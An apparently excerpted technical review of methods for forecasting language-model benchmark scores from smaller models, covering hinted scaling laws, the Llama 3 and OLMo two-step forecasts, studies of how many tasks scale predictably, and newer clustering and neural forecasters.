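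The tests covered MMLU, GSM8K and two language benchmarks, and used OpenLLaMA models saved at different points in training. The predicted loss at which the jump starts was within 0.1 of the true value, and often much closer. In the best cases, the prediction was fitted to models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the jump.

In the invented loss curve given earlier, the loss falls by 0.1 when compute grows tenfold, from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. An error of 0.1 would therefore equal a larger change in compute than the fourfold increase across which the method can predict. The method also predicts only where the score begins to rise, and a safety team would want to know how high it will go.

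A model may score zero on a task only because it had too few attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore kept the task the same but measured pass rates more precisely. Their procedure, PassUntil, samples answers to each question until one or two pass, up to a limit of about 100,000, and divides the number of passes by the number of attempts. It detected pass rates of around one in 100,000 in small models, and these rates improved steadily with model size.

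Researchers in one study trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Before training the largest, they used the others to predict its HumanEval score, with a reported deviation of 0.05%. They also proposed fitting a separate curve to each problem and averaging the predictions. Unlike OpenAI's law, this method predicts the benchmark score itself.

The result is impressive, but the extrapolation was short. The next-largest model had about 1.5 billion parameters, and training text grew in proportion to model size, so the extrapolation factor was only about 2.6, compared with at least 1,000 for OpenAI's. The 0.05% deviation was probably also partly luck, since a different random seed could easily have changed the score by more than that.

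Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, and it works only when a blind guess almost never passes. That rules out multiple choice, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Even on a task where the model names a film from a row of emoji, Hu and colleagues had to remove titles that are common words, such as "It". On some tasks, performance also accelerated in ways the standard law can't fit, so a forecast based on that law would have been too low.

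Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the models hints by showing them the start of a worked solution, showing them the whole solution with some words masked, or letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Models that scored near zero without hints began to solve problems, and their scores rose smoothly as the hints grew. In Delphi, an open series of models of increasing size, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upward scored above 7% on GSM8K when half the words of each solution were visible.

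The forecast relies on hints acting much like extra compute. Suppose that showing half the solution raises a score as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10^20 FLOP and given that hint then performs roughly as a model trained with 10^22 FLOP will perform alone. One formula covers both variables:

score = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(a·C + b·H + c))

C is the logarithm of compute, H is the size of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. F is the score of models that can't yet do the task, A and B are the upper and lower limits of the S-curve, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for a model without hints.

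The standard forecast for the 10^23 FLOP Delphi model on GSM8K, discussed earlier, was 13 points too low. A hinted forecast from the same small models came within 3 points. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

The 21-point difference is partly due to a weak baseline, an S-curve fitted to scores so close to zero that they barely constrained its predictions. The main comparison also covers only cases in which some models scored zero and others did not, where hints should help most. All of these forecasts are backtests.

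Random seeds mattered here too. The Delphi forecasts that used a stronger model's help missed by 3.3 points on average with three training runs for most model sizes, and by 10.2 points with only the original run at each size. A developer who wants the smaller error has to train the ladder of models several times.

Hints also help only if the model can use them. Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP scored at most 12% even with the full worked solution in the prompt, which is why the stronger model's help was necessary. The method also requires a verified solution to every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect such benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve. For long tasks, they suggest replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish. This could in principle extend the method to tests such as breaking into a simulated network, but they have not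 tried it on safety evaluations.

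## Llama 3 and the OLMo model ladder: forecasting single benchmarks in two steps

Hints and fine-tuning make a benchmark easier so that small models' scores are useful for forecasting. A two-step forecast keeps the benchmark unchanged and starts from the probability that each model gives to the correct answers, which usually rises steadily even while the score stays at chance. Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research lab, tested it on its open OLMo 2 models later that year.

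### The procedure

1. Train a model ladder, a series of small models of increasing size that share one recipe.
2. Measure each small model's task loss x on the benchmark. This is the average of −log p over the questions, where p is the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer, with each term divided by the length of the answer. Fit a curve that relates x to training compute C.
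3. Fit a second, S-shaped curve that relates the benchmark score to x.
4. Put the planned model's compute into the first curve to get its task loss, and put that loss into the second curve to get its score.

In their simplest form, the two curves are:

x(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

score(x) = b + a·σ(k(x₀ − x))

The first is the law for pretraining loss, applied to the answers of one benchmark instead of general text. In the second, σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1. The constant b is the score a model gets by guessing, and a + b is the highest score it can reach. The score is halfway between the two when the task loss equals x₀, and k sets how steeply the score changes at that point.

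Forecasters usually measure the answer's length in characters or bytes. This lets them compare models that split text into tokens differently.

### How errors build up

Suppose that a benchmark has four options per question and that the second curve is

score = 0.25 + 0.75·σ(10(x₀ − x)), with x₀ = 1.0.

The table shows what happens if the first step predicts a task loss that is 0.02 too high.

| True task loss | True score | Forecast score | Error in points |
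|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 28.6% | 27.9% | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 45.2% | 42.4% | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 58.8% | 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 79.8% | 76.7% | 3.1 |
| 0.7 | 96.4% | 95.7% | 0.7 |

At the midpoint, a 2% error in the loss changes the score by almost four points. The same error barely changes the score of a model near chance or near 100%. A two-step forecast is therefore least reliable when the large model scores near the midpoint, which is also where a developer can learn the most from the forecast.

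The second step adds more error. If the fitted curve also puts the midpoint at 0.98 instead of 1.0, the forecast for the model in the middle row drops to 55.1%, which is 7.4 points too low. If it puts the midpoint at 1.02, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right. An accurate final forecast is therefore weak evidence that either curve was accurate.

Small models often give little information about the second curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* tests this on GSM8K with the Delphi models, using the loss on worked solutions as the task loss. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted both curves to only the smallest models, the forecast was close to zero at every size and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The task loss was improving, but the S-curve was fitted only to near-zero scores.

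They then added 11 stronger models from other developers to the second fit, as the open project Marin does in its two-step regression. This fixed the S-curve, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in the predicted score, because the largest Delphi model is near the steepest part of the curve. Van Adrichem and colleagues also point out that a developer training beyond the scale of every public model has no stronger models to add.

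Even with suitable data, the S-curve can be hard to fit. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the result is sensitive to the fitting program's starting values and settings.

### Llama 3 405B

Meta's target was a 405-billion-parameter model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP to find the best model size for each budget. It then fitted a straight line to the task losses of these best-sized models, presumably against the logarithm of compute, since a line in compute itself would soon predict a negative loss.

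This step extrapolated by a factor of 3,800 from the largest model in the fit, or about three and a half orders of magnitude, although Meta described the forecast as extending over four orders of magnitude.

For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models to the small ones. The largest Llama 2 model had used about a fiftieth of the target's compute, so Meta had to extrapolate the S-curve over only about a 50-fold increase in compute. That made the second step much safer, but Meta had to assume that a given task loss would correspond to the same score in both model families, even though Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and a different mixture of training data.

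Meta published the outcome for one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, and wrote that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final performance. It plotted the forecast and the result but gave no figure for either in the text. The 96.9% that Meta lists for Llama 3 405B on ARC-Challenge is the post-trained model's score, so it can't be used to calculate the error.

The result is good evidence that the method can work over a long extrapolation, but this may have been an easy case. The post-trained 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 94.8% on the same benchmark. If the pretrained 405B model was also close to the maximum, it was on the flat top of the S-curve, where even a poor loss forecast gives nearly the right score. Someone who guessed 95% would probably have come close too. Meta said it used the method to forecast more than one benchmark, but readers can't tell how accurate its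 other forecasts were.

Meta also used forecasts from small models to make decisions, which is less demanding. Using a scaling law, it estimated that the best model would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and it then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion. It chose the mixture of training data by comparing forecasts for several candidates. An error that affected all the candidates equally would not change the choice, because only their order matters.

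### The OLMo ladder

Ai2's test is more informative because it covers eight benchmarks and gives the error on each. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. They tested both models before the last stage of pretraining.

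Their ladder had four sizes: 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends. The resulting 16 models together used 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3.2% of the 7B model's compute and 1.3% of the 13B model's. The largest single run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so they extrapolated by a factor of about 80 to the 7B model and 200 to the 13B model, far less than Meta did.

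The 7B model was trained on about 28 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. A scaling law based only on compute can't account for this, so Bhagia and colleagues replaced the first curve with Hoffmann and colleagues' law, which has separate terms for parameters and tokens.

They fitted the second curve to about 1,400 data points, most of them from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and a perfect score to keep the fit from breaking down on tasks where the small models do badly.

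All eight benchmarks are multiple choice, but the prompts did not list the options. In this format, called ranked classification, the evaluator computes the model's loss on each option as a continuation of the question and counts the option with the lowest loss as the model's answer.

The table shows the error of each step separately for the 7B model. The third column gives the error in the predicted task loss, and the fourth gives the error in the score when the S-curve is applied to the model's actual task loss. The last two columns give the error of the complete forecast.

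| Benchmark | Questions | Loss error, 7B | Score error from actual loss, 7B | Final error in points, 7B | Final error in points, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exams) | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (practical physics) | 1,838 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 4.3% | 4.7% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
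| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 1,221 | 11.7% | 1.0% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 500 | 1.3% | 8.2% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 13.3% | 4.5% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,172 | 7.0% | 7.6% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B model. On four of the eight benchmarks, the forecasts were within about two points for both models, even though the ladder took little compute to train. On the two ARC benchmarks, the forecasts were off by 8 to 11 points.

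The forecasts for CommonsenseQA and Social IQa were more accurate than the errors in their predicted losses suggest. On CommonsenseQA the fitted S-curve is shallow, so an error of 0.02 in the loss moves the score by at most one point, compared with almost five on HellaSwag. On Social IQa the errors of the two steps partly canceled, so the final forecast was more accurate than the second step alone.

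When Bhagia and colleagues shrank the ladder to a thousandth of the 7B model's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. They advise developers with a fixed budget to prioritize larger ladder models over longer training.

These forecasts are backtests. Bhagia and colleagues compared several versions of the method by their errors on the two targets, which a developer can't do before training the target. They also left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the measurements were noisier.

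Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether one direct formula would have done better than two steps. Krajewski and colleagues found an average error of 1.5 points for direct forecasts and 4.7 for two-step ones, but the direct version that Bhagia and colleagues tried was off by more than 30 points.

### Why the science forecasts failed

On both ARC benchmarks, the first step predicted too high a task loss, and the final predicted scores were too low. For ARC-Challenge, the second step added to the error. The 7B model scored about 61.5%. Even given the model's actual task loss, the S-curve would have predicted a score roughly five points too low, and the error in the predicted loss lowered the prediction by nearly six more.

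Bhagia and colleagues attribute failures like this mainly to noise. The task loss and the score both fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, which makes the points in the fit less reliable and the target score harder to predict. Another possible cause is that small models may still be scoring at chance level. They measured the noise as the standard deviation over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. The noise was low for MMLU and HellaSwag, where the forecasts were good, and higher for the ARC benchmarks and OpenBookQA. OpenBookQA also has only 500 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives its scores a standard error of about two points.

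Noise is part of the explanation, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Bhagia and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the noise in the loss and the error of the second step across ten benchmarks, including the two they had left out. That correlation depends mostly on Winogrande, which had by far the most noise and the largest error. Without Winogrande, the correlation in their published figures is only about 0.3. It is also about 0.3 across all ten benchmarks when the error of the complete forecast is used instead of the error of the second step.

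The fluctuations are also much smaller than the forecast errors. The largest ladder model's score on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the forecast was off by more than 10 points.

The formula fitted for ARC-Challenge implies that even an infinitely large model would have a loss only about 0.05 lower than the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. On MMLU, the difference is about 0.3. The ladder has only four sizes, and fitting to them apparently produced an ARC-Challenge formula in which larger models stop improving almost at once. Noise may well have caused that mistake, which then affected the forecast for the target model.

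*Signal and Noise* (2025) supports the noise account across 30 tasks, using the same ladder to forecast OLMo 2 13B and finding larger errors on the noisier tasks. It treats the spread in scores across the target model's last few checkpoints as a rough lower limit on forecast error. Selecting the MMLU questions that best separate signal from noise made the target model's score much steadier. A developer can estimate this noise on the ladder models and identify which forecasts deserve less trust before training the large model.

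### Other losses and other formats

Task loss doesn't account for the wrong options, which are a major reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this with a loss that compares the correct option with the wrong ones. The second step became more accurate on average, but the complete forecast for MMLU got much worse, with errors of 9.0 and 10.4 points.

The cause was amplification, as in the invented example. The new loss varies over a very narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to a score of 83%. For the 13B model, a 0.6% error in the predicted loss became a 2.9% error in the predicted score.

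Bhagia and colleagues also tried using loss on a large sample of web text instead of task loss. This cut the ARC-Challenge error for the 7B model from 10.4 points to 0.9. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, the errors for the two target models were about 2.0 and 3.5 points, both lower than with task loss. They still recommend task loss as a general rule, because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, the two largest benchmarks, and because web text may resemble some benchmarks more than others. These reasons are sensible, but a developer choosing before training could easily have picked the option that turned out worse on a given benchmark.

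The choice of format limits what the forecasts cover. Developers usually report MMLU in a format where the model sees all the options and answers with a letter. Small models can only guess in this format, and the two OLMo 2 target models also guessed early in training. Their scores then rose quickly on all tasks at once, at around 70,000 training steps for the 7B model and 20,000 for the 13B model.

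Bhagia and colleagues could forecast these scores only by fitting the S-curve to checkpoints of the target models. They used data from up to about half of the 7B model's training and a quarter of the 13B model's, and their MMLU forecasts were within 0.4 points for both. Because this method needs a partly trained model, it might help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to start it.

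Scores differ greatly between formats. The 7B model scored about 49% on MMLU in ranked classification. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on its next family of models, lists letter-format scores of 53% to 73% for OLMo 2 7B on the four parts of MMLU. Some of the gap may come from the last stage of pretraining, which the forecast left out. Even so, a forecast that is accurate to within a point in one format is little help in predicting the score reported in the model's announcement.

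### Forecasts for later models

Bhagia and colleagues applied the same ladder to OLMo 2 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens. Training the model took 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, so the extrapolation factor was nearly 600 and the ladder used 0.45% of the target's compute. Errors were larger overall, but they stayed within three points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Forecasts for the ARC benchmarks were again poor. Bhagia and colleagues do not list MMLU, which had the most accurate forecast for the two smaller models, among the successes.

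For Olmo 3, Ai2 tested 25 models from the OLMo 2 scaling experiments and 70 models from other developers on many benchmarks to find out which benchmarks give useful information at small scale. Where small models score at chance, as they often do on math and code, the researchers compared candidate training data by the loss on correct answers. This is the quantity predicted in the first step of the forecast, but here the researchers did not convert it into a score. *Olmo Hybrid* similarly describes scaling experiments that compare two model designs before Ai2 trains a 7-billion-parameter version of one.

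Meta has also moved toward using scaling laws to compare models. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes fitting a scaling law to small models and calculating how much compute Meta's new recipe needs to reach a given level of performance. Meta reported that the recipe needs less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier model, needed. The announcement doesn't compare a predicted benchmark score with a measured one, so it adds nothing to the record of the Llama 3 forecast.

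Other researchers have reused Meta's procedure at much smaller scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applies it to CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which guessing scores zero. The forecast uses separate curves for 17 of the tasks, averages the 17 predicted scores and rescales the result to estimate the average for all 22. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP and left out of every fit, the forecast was 38.4% and the actual score was 38.7%. Part of that accuracy probably comes from the averaging, since a forecast that is too high on one task can offset one that is too low on another. Averaging does not help a developer who needs to forecast a single dangerous ability.

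## How often benchmarks follow a predictable curve

Meta published the outcome of its two-step forecast for one benchmark, and Ai2 published outcomes for eight. These results show that the method can work, but not how often it would work on a benchmark picked at random. Much of the debate on that question relies on data from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues' *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public text collections (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb) and tested them on 46 tasks.

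### A good forecast of an average

Gadre and colleagues first used models of up to 411 million parameters to predict the loss of two larger models on held-out C4 text. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the actual loss. One of the larger models had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens, an extrapolation factor of about 280. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times as many as the Chinchilla rule recommends, and its extrapolation factor was about 370.

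They then converted the loss into an error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong, averaged over a set of tasks:

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. As the loss falls, the second term grows and the error rate drops.

This step needed larger models, so Gadre and colleagues added one with 1.4 billion parameters to the fit, which reduced the extrapolation factor for the 6.9-billion-parameter target to about 24. For the version trained on RedPajama, the predicted error rate was within 0.05% of the true one. Some of that accuracy must be luck. When they left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the prediction was off by 10.6%, and on RefinedWeb the full method was off by 2.9%.

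Forecasts for single tasks were far worse. The table gives the misses for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% |

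If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, a forecast of its error rate that is off by 80% misses by 24 percentage points. Ai2's ladder forecast HellaSwag to within about two points for two OLMo 2 models, so the benchmark isn't inherently unpredictable. But Ai2 used the loss on the benchmark's own answers, while Gadre and colleagues used the loss on general web text.

The forecasts are backtests, and the average covers only 17 of the 46 tasks. Gadre and colleagues kept a task if at least one of their 154-million-parameter models scored at least 10 points above chance on it. This rule is fair because a developer could apply it before training the large model, but it excludes tasks that small models can't yet do, including MMLU. Forecasters need the most help with those tasks.

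### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed the same results one task at a time. For each of the 46 tasks, they plotted the score against the loss and checked whether the points fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as the exponential above. Only 18 tasks (39%) passed. They sorted the curves for the other 28 into five irregular shapes.

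| Category | What happens as the loss falls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | The score rises along the expected line | CommonsenseQA in DataDecide, a set of small models from Ai2 |
| Inverse | The score falls | Redefine in Google's PaLM models |
| Nonmonotonic | The score changes direction | CommonsenseQA in Gadre and colleagues' models |
| Noisy | The score improves, but with a lot of scatter | Winogrande in Ai2's OLMo ladder |
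| Trendless | The score shows no clear relationship to the loss | BoolQ in DataDecide |
| Breakthrough | The score stays flat, then rises in an S-curve | Three-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 |

Only the nonmonotonic example comes from the 46 tasks themselves. The others illustrate the shapes with models from elsewhere.

At least two of the 18 predictable tasks must be ones that Gadre and colleagues had removed under the 10-point rule, since they kept only 17 tasks and one of those, CommonsenseQA, has a nonmonotonic curve. A task can follow an irregular curve even when small models beat chance on it, and some tasks that the rule removed scale predictably.

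### How the setup changes the curve

To compare models trained on different text, a forecaster has to measure their loss on the same validation text. Lourie and colleagues used held-out C4 and a collection of code in 100 programming languages, and found that the choice of validation text can reverse the comparison.

When HellaSwag scores are plotted against loss on C4, the models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama lie on the same curve. When the scores are plotted against loss on code, the C4 models appear much better, because they reach high scores despite a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models look better when plotted against loss on C4, and the C4 models look better when plotted against loss on code.

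The two plots show the same scores and differ only in the horizontal positions of the points. A likely reason is that RedPajama includes a lot of code and C4 very little, so the C4 models are worse at predicting code than their general ability would suggest. The ranking of the two training collections reverses, but the direction of the curve stays the same. This matters most to a developer who uses such plots to choose training data, and less to one scaling up a single recipe.

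Changes in how researchers build and test models can alter the shape of the curve. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appear both in Gadre and colleagues' results and in DataDecide, using 200 checkpoints from DataDecide models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The two projects share some training datasets, but they differ in model architecture, prompts, the number of solved examples in the prompt, and whether the model sees the answer options. Gadre and colleagues' testing software also offered fewer options on CommonsenseQA.

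CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed greatly in shape and noise. BoolQ looked trendless in DataDecide only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a trend emerged over the wider range in the other project. Lourie and colleagues drew no conclusions from one of the ten benchmarks, Social IQa, because a version of the testing software marked wrong answers as correct. A forecaster who saw only the curve could easily have attributed the effect of that bug to the language models themselves.

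### What 39% measures

The 39% is the share of curves that had a predictable shape. It is not the success rate of forecasts for frontier models, because Lourie and colleagues did not forecast the score of a held-out model. They also give no numerical cutoff for how close a fit has to be.

The count may be too pessimistic for that purpose. Of the study's 104 models, 95 have 411 million parameters or fewer, and only three have 6.9 billion. Many tasks are too hard for models this small, and their curves might become regular at a larger scale. Breakthrough tasks are also counted as failures, although the S-curve in a two-step forecast is meant to fit that shape and can work once some models are past the flat part.

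The figure could also be too optimistic. A curve that looks regular over the observed range can bend later, as Hindsight Neglect did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even when a task follows the expected curve, the forecast can be far off, because small errors in the fitted constants matter more the further the curve is extrapolated.

The 46 tasks aren't a random sample either. They include HellaSwag twice, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with ten. Even if they were a random sample, 18 out of 46 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 25% to 53%. The study does establish that irregular curves are common on well-known benchmarks, so a forecaster has to check each task before extrapolating from it.

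### Three methods with smaller errors

Three later papers report average errors of about two points or less. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple extrapolate scores directly from compute. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) groups questions by difficulty and extrapolates each group. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues at New York University, 2026) replaces the formula with a small neural network. The New York University team includes all three researchers behind the 39% finding.

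| Method | What the forecast uses | Largest model predicted | Benchmarks | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (Krajewski and colleagues) | Runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP | 17 billion parameters | 12 | 2.0 |
| Clustering (Xu and colleagues) | Eight models of 122 million to 12 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 8 | 1.55 |
| Neural (Hu and colleagues) | Past runs of small models, and the first fifth of the run being predicted | 12 billion parameters | 66 | 1.99 |

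These errors can't be ranked against one another, because the benchmarks, the extrapolation factors and even the information available to the forecaster differ.

#### Direct forecasts from compute

Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

Q = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

They then fit a power law with two constants, A and α:

−ln Q = A·C^(−α)

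For example, suppose a model scores 44% on a benchmark with four options. Q is then 0.25 and −ln Q is 1.37. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts −ln Q by 30%, the score rises to 54% after the first increase and 63% after the second. The formula resembles OpenAI's law for coding problems, but OpenAI took the logarithm for each problem before averaging. Krajewski and colleagues average before taking the logarithm, so their law predicts the benchmark score itself.

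Their errors on the larger held-out runs ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. The average over the 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, slightly higher than the 1.5 they report in their comparison with two-step forecasts. This law holds only for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' law, had an average error of 1.8 points on its own held-out runs.

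The 12 benchmarks include mathematics and programming, so the result is more impressive than it would be for easy multiple-choice tests alone. But they don't include MMLU or any of the BIG-Bench tasks that show many of the known irregularities. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that scores on mixed benchmarks like BIG-Bench can rise in steps or change direction.

The training data, which was 10% mathematical reasoning and 15% code, also helped make the scores predictable. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, the models scored at chance on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. Only eight tasks rose more than 10 points above chance, and the researchers fitted curves to those eight. The regularity therefore depends on the training mixture as well as the benchmark, and may not hold if the mixture changes. Fitting only the tasks that worked is reasonable, but like the exclusion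 of near-chance runs described earlier, it makes the method look better than it is. All of the forecasts are also backtests, checked against models that had already been trained.

#### Grouping questions by difficulty

Xu and colleagues start from the observation that questions within one benchmark improve at different rates. A single curve for the whole benchmark has to average over all of them. Their method has five steps:

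1. Each small model answers every question 100 times. A question's pass rates, listed from the smallest model to the largest, describe its difficulty.
2. A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar lists, with at least ten questions in a group, and sets aside those that fit nowhere.
3. The researchers fit a curve to each group's score: y(C) = g + (1 − g)·exp(−aC^(−b) − c). Here g is the score from guessing, a and b control how the score rises with compute, and c keeps the score from reaching 100%.
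4. They discard groups whose curves barely rise or level off too low. They extrapolate the rest and average the results, weighting each group by its size.
5. They convert this average into a score for the full benchmark, using a smooth curve that relates the two scores in models they have already tested.

Grouping questions by difficulty helps because an average of logarithms doesn't determine the benchmark score when some questions are much harder than others, as in the HumanEval example. The problem is small when the questions are similarly difficult.

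The target model had 70 billion parameters and used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The extrapolation factor was about 27, calculated from the model sizes and token counts in an earlier version of the paper by Xu and colleagues. The forecast had an average error of 1.55 points, and its largest error was 2.7 points, on GSM8K. A direct forecast with a single curve had an average error of 3.1 points and a largest error of 6.0. A two-step forecast based on general loss did worse, with an average error of 5.3 points and a largest error of 9.4.

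The method extrapolates only from groups of questions that scale well enough. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, these groups contained 53% of the questions. The share was 77% on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 94% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Because of the method's last step, the reported errors still cover every question. This is an advantage over OpenAI's forecast, which left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems.

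That last step is also the weak point, because it can rely on a model about as large as the target. Xu and colleagues used Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, or a mixture-of-experts model of their own to help determine the conversion curve. In the earlier version of the paper, which used a simpler conversion curve, removing these models raised the average error from about 1.6 points to 4.0, which is worse than the plain direct forecast. A developer training the largest model in the world would have no comparable model to use.

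The error also depended on the forecaster's choices. With each of four other clustering algorithms, the average error for the same target was at least 2.5 points. One of the four, with an error of 2.8 points, formed tighter groups than the algorithm Xu and colleagues preferred. Tightness can be measured before training, so a developer who used it to choose an algorithm could have picked that one. Xu and colleagues also replaced the conversion curve between the two versions of the paper, when they already knew the 70-billion-parameter model's scores. The error on BBH fell from 1.8 points to 0.5, while the error on DROP, a reading test, rose from 0.2 to 1.1.

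They also ran a harder test on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They kept the question groups from their ordinary models and predicted seven benchmarks. The average error doubled to 3.1 points, and the largest was 8.1. A direct forecast had a higher average error, 4.0 points, but was closer on four of the seven benchmarks. Clustering had the lower average largely because of AGIEval, a collection of human exams, where it missed by 0.6 points and the direct forecast missed by 7.8.

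#### A neural network as the forecaster

Hu and colleagues argue that no single formula can describe rising, flat and falling curves, so they trained a network with 19.5 million parameters to recognize them. Its training examples came from 144 DataDecide runs, which cover six model sizes on each of 24 datasets. The network predicts a partly trained model's later scores in the same run from its scores so far and the probabilities that model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of validation text.

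Individual token probabilities are included because two models with the same average loss can make very different predictions. One might give every correct token a moderate probability, while the other gives most correct tokens a probability near 1 and a few a probability near 0. An ordinary two-step forecast would predict the same benchmark score for both.

The researchers tested the network on new random seeds, on runs with unfamiliar training data and on other model families, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. In each test the network received the first 20% of a run and predicted the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, the S-curves used in two-step forecasts. It also did well on 13 tasks left out of its training.

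A forecast of this kind can help a developer decide whether to stop a run, but it is available only after a fifth of the compute has been used, so it cannot be made before training starts. The network predicts later points in the same run, which is also easier than predicting a larger model's results from those of smaller models.

The comparison favors the logistic curves in some ways and the network in others. Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not know, but not the early scores of the run being predicted. They also fitted the curves to DataDecide and then applied them to Pythia and other unfamiliar models, where the curves' errors were about four times as large as on new seeds of familiar runs. A developer would normally fit the curves to its own models. About 90% of the improvement remained when the network was given only past scores and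 no token probabilities, so the probabilities contributed little.

Most of the 66 tasks appear to come from one benchmark, MMLU. The paper lists errors for nine separate benchmarks and a combined error for MMLU, and the published averages work out exactly if the other 57 tasks are MMLU's 57 subjects. The headline error is therefore mostly the error on MMLU, which was 2.0 points. MMLU scores varied little among these models, so always predicting the average score from the training runs would have missed by only 3.9 points. On BoolQ, the network missed by 5.3 points, and a more flexible formula did slightly better.

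Hu and colleagues give a range for each prediction, which few other forecasters do. The network's 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. The network also predicted with 76.6% accuracy which of two runs would end with the higher score, compared with 63.7% for logistic curves and 50% for chance.

### Poorly tuned small models

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the 2026 study of very small models discussed earlier, Lourie and colleagues instead attribute unreliable scaling laws to poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as learning rate and batch size. They argue that even tiny models follow regular curves, but only when their settings are close to the best possible, and that most researchers don't search hard enough for such settings.

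Researchers trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with hundreds of random settings at each size, fitted a law to the best results, and tested it on models of up to 268 million parameters. With 4 settings per size, no law was visible, and with 16 the fit was still unreliable. With 64, the law was clear but its predictions were imprecise, and with 256 they were accurate.

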